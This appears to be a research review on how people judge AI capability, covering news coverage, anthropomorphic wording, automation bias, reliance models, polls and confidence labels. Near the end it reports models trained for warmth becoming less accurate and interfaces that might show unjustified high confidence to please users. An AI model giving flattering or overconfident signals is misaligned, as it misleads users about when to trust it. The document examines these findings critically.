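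| Reporter's own trial | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible if the reporter recognises them |
| Expert's opinion | Hidden | Hidden | The expert's, not the model's | Those the expert mentions |

Reporters learn the most about a system by trying it themselves, but a few attempts can't establish a success rate, and sometimes no trial is possible. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a large set of mathematical results from an internal model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, which is much better evidence of accuracy than most announcements contain.

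Experts can have reasons to exaggerate too. Altmeyer and colleagues argued in 2024 that commercial stakes and overloaded conferences encourage AI researchers to overstate their results. The first version of the paper claiming that language models learn maps of the world went viral, and the researchers made more careful claims in a later version. In *AI Hype in Journalism*, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026) trace hype to several causes, including the habits of journalism, the algorithms of digital media and the prestige of technical experts.

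### Is the coverage hype?

Several studies have found newspaper coverage of AI less enthusiastic than the word "hype" suggests. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies were mostly cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses than speculative futures. An earlier study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, also found the reporting more critical than people had assumed.

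Vicsek and colleagues found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Reporters may pick up their sources' optimism, but articles with no other sources may also tend to be about product launches, which would sound positive anyway.

A cautious tone in news about AI may reflect how negative news coverage is in general rather than a judgement about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI puts unusual emphasis on cautionary values. Much of this extra emphasis disappeared after the researchers allowed for how negative the articles were overall, and North American news is also more negative about other subjects.

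An article's tone is also separate from how capable it makes AI seem. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about AI's effects on society and the economy. A journalist who warns that AI will put lawyers out of work is writing negatively about AI, but assumes it can do much of a lawyer's job. Such coverage could therefore lead readers to overestimate AI.

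Tone also doesn't show how often articles report successes rather than failures, and even an equal balance could mislead. Suppose a model succeeds at 97 tasks in 100, and a newspaper runs one story about a success and one about a failure. A reader who treated the stories as a sample would put the success rate at 50%. A better test of accuracy would compare what articles imply about a named model with its results on the same kind of task.

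### How often do reporters write that AI "thinks"?

Reporters often describe chatbots as doing things, but less often as having minds. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) studied 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets. According to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, 1,631 of the articles were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5% presented the model as something that acts, while 8.8% described it as having mental abilities, such as thinking. The researchers found no articles that described a model as having feelings.

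Only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly denied that it had some ability to act or think. The use of mental words varied between outlets but not reliably between regions. Some writers used such words to attack chatbots as "bullshitters".

Researchers at Iowa State University also found less language that humanises AI than they expected. News From The States reports that, in context, even verbs such as "learns" did not always imply that AI is like a person. "Learn" is a standard technical term in this field, so simply counting verbs would exaggerate how often reporters humanise AI.

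In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became much more common after ChatGPT arrived. Freire and colleagues argue that a verb such as "says" encourages readers to see its subject as an intentional speaker. But "says" is also the shortest way to report a chatbot's answer, so it may have spread more because reporters were now quoting chatbots than because of what they believed about AI.

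### Does human-like language change readers' views?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how readers see it. Their 815 US participants, none with a background in computer science or AI, answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch.

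For each subject, the researchers prepared two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The edits replaced verbs associated with people and changed who was acting, so "AI is crafting content" could become "AI is being used to produce content". A fifth group, called Doomsday, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

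The questions gave 13 measures of opinion, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will match doctors and teachers. For each measure, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does.

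| Comparison of the two wordings | Measures favouring no effect | Inconclusive | Measures favouring an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subjects combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

This is fairly good evidence that reading human-like language once has little or no effect on most of these opinions. The one exception was weak evidence of an effect on whether people think AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. With 13 measures, one weak positive result could easily be chance. But this question and a similar one about doctors are the closest to measures of judged capability, and the doctors result was inconclusive for language models. Neither question was about how well a current model performs, so a small effect on how capable people think AI is remains possible.

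The Doomsday articles did make people more negative about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor of 147,324 means that views almost certainly changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. People also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but the questions on that topic differed before and after the reading, which might explain part of the shift. This difference matters much less when comparing the two wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

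The same articles didn't seem to change opinions about AI replacing human workers; the data favoured no change by a factor of seven. People can evidently become more worried about AI without raising their estimate of how well it will compare with doctors and teachers.

Hou and colleagues suggest that an article's substance may matter more than its style. For example, both versions of the language-model articles told participants that OpenAI's o1 models performed about as well as PhD students on difficult benchmarks. Readers who believe this have reason to think highly of AI, whatever verbs the article uses. But the experiment lasted less than an hour on average, and years of reading "AI thinks" might have an effect that one session does not.

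### Three withdrawals out of 722

If what a story reports matters more than the verbs it uses, its numbers deserve particular care. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

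Headlines about the release could leave readers with very different impressions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) mentions the results but no withdrawals. Retraction Watch's headline gives both the three withdrawals and the total. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) mentions the three withdrawals and the sign error but not the total of 722, so someone who saw only that headline couldn't tell what share of the papers had been withdrawn.

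The rest of that headline is about the mathematician Terence Tao reposting a call to stop working with OpenAI. According to the article, the group that issued the call was objecting to the release of more than 700 documents at once, which it considered a display of power. Someone who read only the headline could easily think the call was a reaction to the error.

A wrong sign in a long research proof can be hard to spot, but a sign error sounds like a mistake in a child's homework. Readers who judge AI by what humans find hard would therefore treat the error as strong evidence of low ability.

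Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, so the withdrawals are a poor reason to dismiss the whole collection. But 0.4% isn't the error rate either, for several reasons:

- It includes only errors that came to light within a day. If specialists had closely read 60 manuscripts by then, the three bad ones would be 5% of those they had checked.
- It leaves out errors that OpenAI could repair. 金融界 reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. Including them brings the share to 2.4%, but some of the revisions only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.
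- It treats the three withdrawals as separate failures, although all of them came from one mistake.
- It mixes proofs that a computer has checked with proofs that nobody may have checked yet. If half of the manuscripts had computer-checked proofs, the withdrawals would be 0.8% of the rest. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, notes that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in results without such proofs.

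TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups of results therefore represent a success rate of roughly 9%, and some of those results are only partial progress. A headline saying that the model failed on nine problems in ten would be about right, but would badly mislead readers who didn't know that these were open research problems.

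These figures also don't show what happened on the other 3,600 or so problems. A model that reports it found no proof is much more useful than one that confidently presents a false proof, even if both solve the same number of problems.

### What do journalists themselves believe?

There is little evidence on how journalists judge what AI can do. Content analyses show what journalists publish, which depends on editors, sources and house style as well as the journalists' own judgment. To learn whether journalists overestimate or underestimate AI, researchers would need to ask them to estimate a model's accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues did with lay readers.

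Columnists do offer an overall judgement of AI. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a September column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". They contrasted a typical manager, who uses AI mostly to search and write emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who watches it improve all day and worries that it could destroy humanity.

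These two impressions are compatible, because one is about how useful AI is now and the other is about what it might become. Neither is an estimate of what current models can do.

VandeHei and Allen cite no survey for their account of the two groups. They may exaggerate how much an unimpressed manager and an amazed insider disagree about what AI can already do, since Anthropic's staff and the public reportedly had similar views on this.

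The column also suggests that insiders may be alarmed because they know about progress that outsiders don't. AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early information about later models months in advance. A reporter who hears a warning based on an unreleased model usually can't test it, and has to decide how far to trust someone whose employer has a financial interest in making the model sound powerful.

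## What misjudgement does to reliance, perceived risk and policy

A wrong estimate of what AI can do causes harm when someone acts on it. A worker may accept a bad answer or reject a good one, and a government may prepare for the wrong dangers. But people also have reasons for using or avoiding AI that have little to do with how capable they think it is, so relying on it too much or too little doesn't prove that they misjudged it.

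### Accepting wrong answers

The 2023 experiment cited earlier for the idea that AI's abilities are jagged is also a well-known study of reliance at work. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks about developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher.

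The other task was a brand strategy case that required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Those without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion. GPT-4 is old, and a current model might well catch the clue. The more lasting finding is that experienced people, doing work much like their own, often did not notice when the tool had failed.

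Training doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained them. The trial had no group without AI, so it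 can't show whether physicians would have done better by ignoring GPT-4o.

Accepting a wrong answer can also be a reasonable response to misleading experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones went from 79.7% to 19.8%.

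After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist with no prior opinion of the system could reasonably have expected about 92% (11/12) of the next ones to be correct. The true rate was 70%, so the radiologists may have overestimated the system by about 20 points because the researchers had shown them an unrepresentative sample.

Knowing the subject seems to reduce this kind of error without removing it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI had got wrong, and lay people on 75.5%. Both groups did significantly better on those questions when they saw no AI suggestion.

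### Refusing good answers

The same people can accept too many wrong answers and refuse too many right ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. With one form of assistance, people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Getting people to trust AI more or less in general would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

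People may also refuse good advice because of how accepting it would look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings could earn them a better-paid second job. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

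Workers in the second group switched to the AI's answer less often (26.2% of the time, against 30.5%), and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Because Almog assigned the groups at random and both had the same AI, a lower opinion of its ability is unlikely to explain the difference. The workers mainly feared that using AI heavily would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The fear was justified, at least when other workers evaluated them. Rehired workers who rated their peers penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

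Almog also cites field studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals relied too little on AI recommendations. The usual explanation is that they were overconfident in their own judgement. If so, they may have estimated the AI's ability correctly but overestimated their own.

### How each error changes effort and results

Qi and Wang offer a mathematical model of what happens when workers misjudge an AI system and adjust their effort to match. For each project, a worker spends a fixed time on setup, the AI makes an attempt, and the worker then reviews and corrects the result. If the AI succeeds by itself with probability a, and the worker spends time t on review, the project succeeds with probability

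1 − (1 − a) × e^(−t)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the t that would produce the most successes if their estimate of a were correct.

In an invented example, setup takes an hour, an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures (1 − e^(−1)), and the worker has 100 hours. The AI actually succeeds on 30% of projects. The results are as follows.

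| Worker's estimate of the AI's success rate | Review per project | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 minutes | 50 | 74% | 37.2 |
| 30% (correct) | 36 minutes | 63 | 62% | 38.5 |
| 50% | None | 100 | 30% | 30.0 |
| Worker doesn't use AI | 69 minutes of own work | 47 | 68% | 31.8 |

A worker who underestimates the AI by 20 points loses 1.3 successful projects, while one who overestimates it by 20 points loses 8.5 and would do better without the AI.

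A better model can even reduce output. Suppose this worker previously had a weaker model that succeeded on 16% of projects, and the worker thought it succeeded on 29%, which is the same degree of overestimation by Qi and Wang's measure. The worker would have spent about 37 minutes reviewing each project and finished 33.9 successfully. With the stronger model, they stop reviewing and finish 30. Qi and Wang prove that once overestimation passes a certain threshold, there is always some range over which a better model reduces output. When workers underestimate AI, a better model never reduces their output, although they gain less from it than they could.

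Overestimation looks even worse from the employer's side. The employer pays for AI on every project, so it would prefer more review and fewer projects than even a well-informed worker would choose. Overestimation moves workers further from that preference, while slight underestimation moves them closer. Qi and Wang note that some companies nevertheless judge staff partly by how much AI they use, which rewards overestimation, the more expensive mistake.

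In this model, a wrong result only wastes time. In medicine or law, unchecked errors would also do damage, so overestimating AI would be worse than the table shows. But the person who underestimates AI in this model still uses it. Someone who gave it up entirely would lose 6.7 successful projects, which is much closer to the loss from overestimating it.

### Does thinking AI is more capable make it seem more dangerous?

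Someone who raises their estimate of AI's ability should worry less, at least for each use, about risks from AI that does its job badly, such as a wrong diagnosis or an invented legal citation. They should worry more about risks from AI that does its job well, such as mass unemployment, skilled cyberattacks or a system that people can no longer control.

Even for the first kind, total risk can rise as AI improves, because people use a better system more. If a hospital's AI makes errors in 5% of cases instead of 10%, but doctors use it three times as often, the number of errors goes up by half.

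Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the gap between public and expert concern depends on the risk. In its surveys from August to October 2024, similar shares of the public (66%) and AI experts (70%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. But 56% of the public and only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses.

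Experts don't always expect less disruption than the public. 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. Perhaps the experts had more faith in self-driving vehicles. But forecasts like this depend on prices, laws and demand as well as capability, so they are a poor measure of what either group thinks AI can do.

### What the polls measured

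The Anthropic Public Record is one of the few polls that asked directly about AI's present ability (Anthropic, 2026). In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks today. For research, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans, compared with 44% for service and support.

These answers are estimates of capability, but nobody can mark them right or wrong, because "research" could mean looking up a fact or running a laboratory, and respondents may have had very different AI tools in mind.

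People were more willing to have AI involved in their own work on the kinds of task where they thought it was more competent. But even on the tasks where they rated it highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement, so people can evidently think well of AI's abilities and still refuse its help.

Job loss was the most common worry in the poll, at 64%. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about it than those with a high school education or less, perhaps because their work overlaps more with what AI can do. But people who used AI at work every day were less worried than people who didn't use AI at all (54% against 70%). Daily users may have seen AI's limitations, learned to benefit from it, or been more optimistic to begin with. To test whether thinking AI is capable makes people afraid of it, researchers would need to compare how capable each person thinks AI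 is with how much they fear it, and allow for differences such as occupation and age.

About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home. This group was less worried about every listed harm, yet 74% wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all respondents. Experts and the public also had similar views on regulation in Pew's survey, where 56% of experts and about six in ten US adults were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

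This may be because people can support regulation for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable may want companies to pay for its mistakes, while someone who thinks it is powerful may want companies to pay if criminals misuse it. Both could choose legal liability, which 47% of Anthropic's respondents put among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity. Misjudging AI may therefore have more effect on which risks people want rules to address than on whether they want rules.

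Polls about the pace of AI are even weaker evidence of how capable people think it is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in September 2026, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. People could think development is too fast because they expect AI to surpass humans soon, or because they believe companies are forcing a useless product on everyone. In 2023, 49% thought development was too fast, according to *Sentience Institute's AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Concern has probably grown since then, though differences between the surveys may explain part of the increase. Neither survey shows whether people's estimates of AI's ability rose too.

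### Experiments on perceived risk

A better test would change how capable people think AI is and then measure their concern. In one of the closest studies, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) instead told some of their 2,440 US participants that AI could transform work by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no forecast. Each forecast increased concern about unemployment, but an earlier date generally didn't increase it further. None changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

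This could mean that people's views on policy don't depend much on how soon they expect powerful AI. But the participants may not have believed the dates. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which dates the survey to March 2024, reports that most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. An experiment that doesn't change a belief can't show what effect the belief has. The experiment was also about when a future system would arrive, and someone can expect transformative AI by 2030 while thinking poorly of today's chatbots.

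A single event can shift people's estimates of risk. At a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and a starting estimate of 50% suggests many were already worried. The talk was about danger, so the rise doesn't show that people came to think AI was more capable.

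Neither study separates capability from danger. Researchers could do so by giving some people accurate test results for a current model, checking that their estimates of its ability had changed, and then asking separately how worried they are about wrong diagnoses and about cyberattacks. If the argument about the two kinds of risk is right, people who learn that the model is better than they thought should worry less about wrong diagnoses and more about cyberattacks. A single question about "concern" might show no change, because the two effects could cancel out.

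### Which error does more harm in policy?

People who overestimate AI can give it jobs it isn't fit for. Qi and Wang describe an American lawyer who filed AI-generated case citations with fabricated quotations in a federal court in 2023, and whom the court sanctioned. They also cite the payments company Klarna, which advertised that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents but later brought back human workers. Hou and colleagues mention critics who worry that exaggerated ideas of AI's ability also influence public decisions, such as whether police should use facial recognition.

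Overestimation can misdirect rules as well. Legislators who think current AI is almost never wrong might concentrate on what much stronger systems could do and neglect the mistakes of systems already in use. They might also overestimate how well people catch those mistakes. A law could require a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial missed many of the planted errors even after training.

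Underestimating AI can delay preparation. Governments need time to pass laws, hire technical staff and retrain workers, and organisations need time to secure their computer systems. If a law takes three years to have any effect and the capability it addresses arrives in two, people are unprotected for a year. Anyone who waits for proof of the capability before preparing will be late by however long the preparation takes.

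One argument for considering overestimation worse is that it has already harmed people, and wrong decisions are hard to notice when nobody checks the output. Others can answer that underestimation is worse because a company can withdraw a bad chatbot, as Klarna partly did, but a government can't prepare for a crisis after it has started. Each argument holds in some cases, since Klarna could rehire staff but someone who received the wrong medical treatment because of AI may never recover.

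The size of the misjudgement also matters less than whether it changes a decision. Suppose preparing for a dangerous capability costs 1 unit and being unprepared for it costs 10. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of the capability arriving is above 10%. A government that puts the chance at 5% when it is really 20% will not prepare, and faces an expected loss of 2 units that it could have avoided by paying 1. A government that puts the chance at 20% when it is really 5% pays 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Underestimation does more harm here, but if preparation cost 4 units, the government that prepared unnecessarily would be worse off.

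Because people can either overestimate or underestimate AI systems, policymakers have a reason to start with measures that are cheap or would be useful in both cases. Independent testing, for example, can show both that a system is too unreliable for hospitals and that it is capable enough to help with cyberattacks. Banning a whole class of systems is riskier because it depends more on a single estimate of what they can do.

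### GPT-5 and the supposed plateau

A judgement about one model can become an argument about policy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disappointed many people who had expected a larger advance, and some took this as a sign that AI progress was levelling off. If they were right, governments had less reason to prepare early for much more capable systems and could concentrate on the faults of existing ones.

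That argument treats disappointment as a measure of progress, but a model can improve as fast as its predecessors did and still disappoint people who expected more. Even a release that does show slower progress is limited evidence of a plateau. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that progress was levelling off, and that a disappointing release was twice as likely if it was (80% against 40%). After such a release, they should raise that chance to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32) = 33%. Continued progress would still be twice as likely as a plateau, and in the earlier example that would easily have justified preparing.

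Later models kept improving. By August 2026, a year after GPT-5, OpenAI had announced solutions to major open problems in mathematics. Progress remained uneven, and GPT-5.5 still got only about a tenth of the items right in the 2026 test of examining pictures carefully. Someone who had concluded from GPT-5 that AI would soon stop improving would have badly underestimated it in mathematics, but rightly doubted it on some tasks that people find easy.

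It is harder to tell what harm the mistake did. Governments had other reasons to delay AI laws, including lobbying and competition with other countries. Blaming the delay on a misjudgement of GPT-5 would require evidence that officials put off a particular decision because they expected a plateau, and that acting sooner would have prevented some harm.

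## Which ways of describing capability help people judge it

Better information about the AI systems they use might help people avoid some of this harm. Researchers have proposed changing the system's wording, its interface, the training its users get, the model itself or the published claims about it.

### Warnings and less human wording

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same beside right and wrong answers, so at best it can lower people's average estimate of the chatbot's ability when that estimate is too high. If the estimate is too low, as it may be for the best models on written exams, the notice could lower it further.

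Freire and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already clear. New York requires operators of AI companions to repeat the message every three hours in a long conversation. These notices identify the system as AI but don't cover how often it is right, so someone can know that a chatbot is software and still expect too much of its medical advice.

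The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested stronger reminders. New users could get a short introduction to what the system is and how its human-like manner might affect them. The interface could regularly invite them to change the chatbot's personality, as players do with a character in a role-playing game. Or the chatbot could occasionally drop its role and remind them that it is playing one. Freire and colleagues describe these as proposals that still need testing.

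They also recommend writing that a system "processes" a question rather than "understands" it. "Processes" may be the more accurate word, but the evidence that such changes affect people's estimates is weak. In one experiment they cite, by Cohn and colleagues, a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" did not seem more human overall, and the effects on perceived accuracy were small and inconsistent. Hou and colleagues similarly found that human-like verbs in articles barely changed readers' opinions.

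### Confidence shown beside each answer

Confidence labels can help people judge individual answers in a way a general warning can't, because they vary from one answer to the next. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers alone. They then saw advice from what appeared to be an AI system, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles, which made it better than most people, since participants in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

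On eight puzzles the label was helpful, showing high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, and on the other five it showed moderate confidence.

| | Label pointed the right way | Label pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Usefulness of the advice, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

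Appropriate reliance here is the share of cases where people benefited from correct advice or resisted wrong advice. It also includes cases where they already agreed with the AI and grew more confident when both were right, or less confident when both were wrong.

People who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice switched more than half the time if the advice was labeled high confidence, but mostly kept their answer if it was labeled low confidence. People who started with the right answer usually kept it when the advice was wrong, but they gave it up more often if that advice was labeled high confidence.

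Fregosi and colleagues call the directionally correct labels "calibrated", but these labels improved discrimination, because they separated right advice from wrong.

The result shows that people follow advice labelled "high" more than advice labelled "low", and that this helps or hurts them depending on whether the label points the right way. It does not compare a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one, because everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together. Only eight of the 15 high and low labels pointed the right way, which is barely better than chance, and nobody had told the participants how accurate the labels were. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles might explain part of the gap.

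The researchers suggest that people sensed when the confidence labels were wrong, because people rated advice with wrong labels slightly less useful. But people also rated high-confidence advice much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), so the small difference could have arisen if the correct labels included a few more high-confidence ones.

Fregosi and colleagues used words rather than numbers because people, including researchers, interpret the same percentage differently. One study they cite treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. The advantage of numbers is that people can check them. If a system states 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about 80 should be right, whereas "highly confident" doesn't commit it to a particular rate. People can also learn to use numbers, as they did in the betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues,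 but only if the model's figures are informative.

### Training and practice with feedback

Teaching people how AI works doesn't reliably change how capable they think it is. Freire and colleagues describe a school course on conversational AI, by Van Brummelen and colleagues, that improved students' understanding of several topics. In a related study, students thought Amazon's assistant Alexa was more intelligent after a week of programming workshops than they had before. They also felt closer to it and did not find it significantly less human-like. Their higher opinion wasn't necessarily mistaken, but it suggests that technical lessons don't automatically make people less impressed.

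Training meant to improve users' decisions has also had disappointing results for the physicians in the Pakistani trial and the consultants who received an introduction to prompting.

Practice with immediate feedback looks more promising, since people learned from it in both the betting game and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with colour-coded maths problems. An employer could try this with 40 questions from past work whose answers are known. Staff would estimate the chance that each of the model's answers was right, then immediately find out whether it was. At the end, they would compare their estimates with the results. The questions would have to resemble future work, or staff could be misled like the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began.

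If a model's errors share no visible pattern, people who practice with it can learn its average accuracy from feedback, but not which answers to check.

### Models that fail where people expect

Another approach is to make the model itself more predictable, as *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) argues. Zhou and colleagues tested several model families, including GPT and LLaMA, on tasks such as addition and anagrams, with questions that ranged from easy to hard for people. The models did worse on harder questions, as people would expect, but they weren't reliable enough at any level of difficulty for users to safely stop checking. The larger, more heavily trained models also declined to answer less often than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed.

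Where a model's errors fall can matter as much as how many it makes. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 tasks right, and half the tasks are easy for people. If one model's ten errors are all on hard tasks, a user who knows this can catch them by checking the 50 hard tasks. If the other model makes five errors on each half, the user has to check all 100.

Later studies show that the mismatch has continued, although they cover narrow tasks:

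- *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from simple tests and found that almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test.
- In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed each of them 98% of the time. Models seemed to agree with each other about which puzzles were hard more than they agreed with people, so a user who learns one model's odd gaps may have learned something about others.
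- *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on those that people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong. The researchers could not find a single reason.

The last result is also a mismatch, but a harmless one for most users. Someone who checks the model's answers to hard puzzles wastes some time, while someone who doesn't check its answers to easy ones may miss an error. The worthwhile way for developers to make a model match people's expectations is to remove its errors on easy tasks, though making it worse at hard ones would also reduce the mismatch. These studies measure the mismatch, but an experiment would still have to show that people judge a model more accurately once its developers have reduced it.

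### Predicting success from what a task demands

A model's errors may be predictable even if they don't follow what people find difficult. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues scored questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's past results show what level of each demand it can usually handle. A program can then compare this profile with the demands of a new question and estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

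The researchers tried this on 15 models and 63 tasks. The predictions were better than those of programs that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. This is good evidence that success is partly predictable, but not that people make better decisions when they see the predictions. The scales could also help explain a forecast, since "This needs more specialist knowledge than the model usually handles" is easier to act on than "62%".

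Asking a model how hard a task is doesn't yet reliably predict whether it will succeed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam on a scale from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. Adding a red herring to a task lowered the rate of correct answers by about 13 points on average, with the largest drops where the models were most confident. A useful forecast therefore needs a record of the model's performance as well as its self-assessment.

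### When honest signals are less popular

Companies have a reason to prefer signals that please users over signals that inform them. In the puzzle experiment, showing high rather than low confidence raised the usefulness rating by 0.61 points, while showing a label that correctly signalled whether to trust the advice raised it by only 0.12. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore display high confidence whether or not it was justified. A short delay can also make answers seem a little more thoughtful without improving them.

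A pleasing manner can come with lower accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth, on questions with checkable answers. The warmer versions were wrong 7.43 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. This was a large increase, since the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Those models are now old, and a better training method might avoid the loss. But a user who takes warmth as a sign of competence would trust the less accurate version more.

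Freire and colleagues think designers should keep some human-like features that make a system easier or more comfortable to use. They want user tests to check both whether people like the design and whether their trust in the system remains accurate.

Making an AI system look more confident than it is can also improve people's accuracy, as it sometimes did in an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that Fregosi and colleagues cite. This can happen when people are too reluctant to take good advice. In the puzzle experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 50% right, compared with about 26% for people working alone, so labelling every suggestion "highly confident" could have raised scores.

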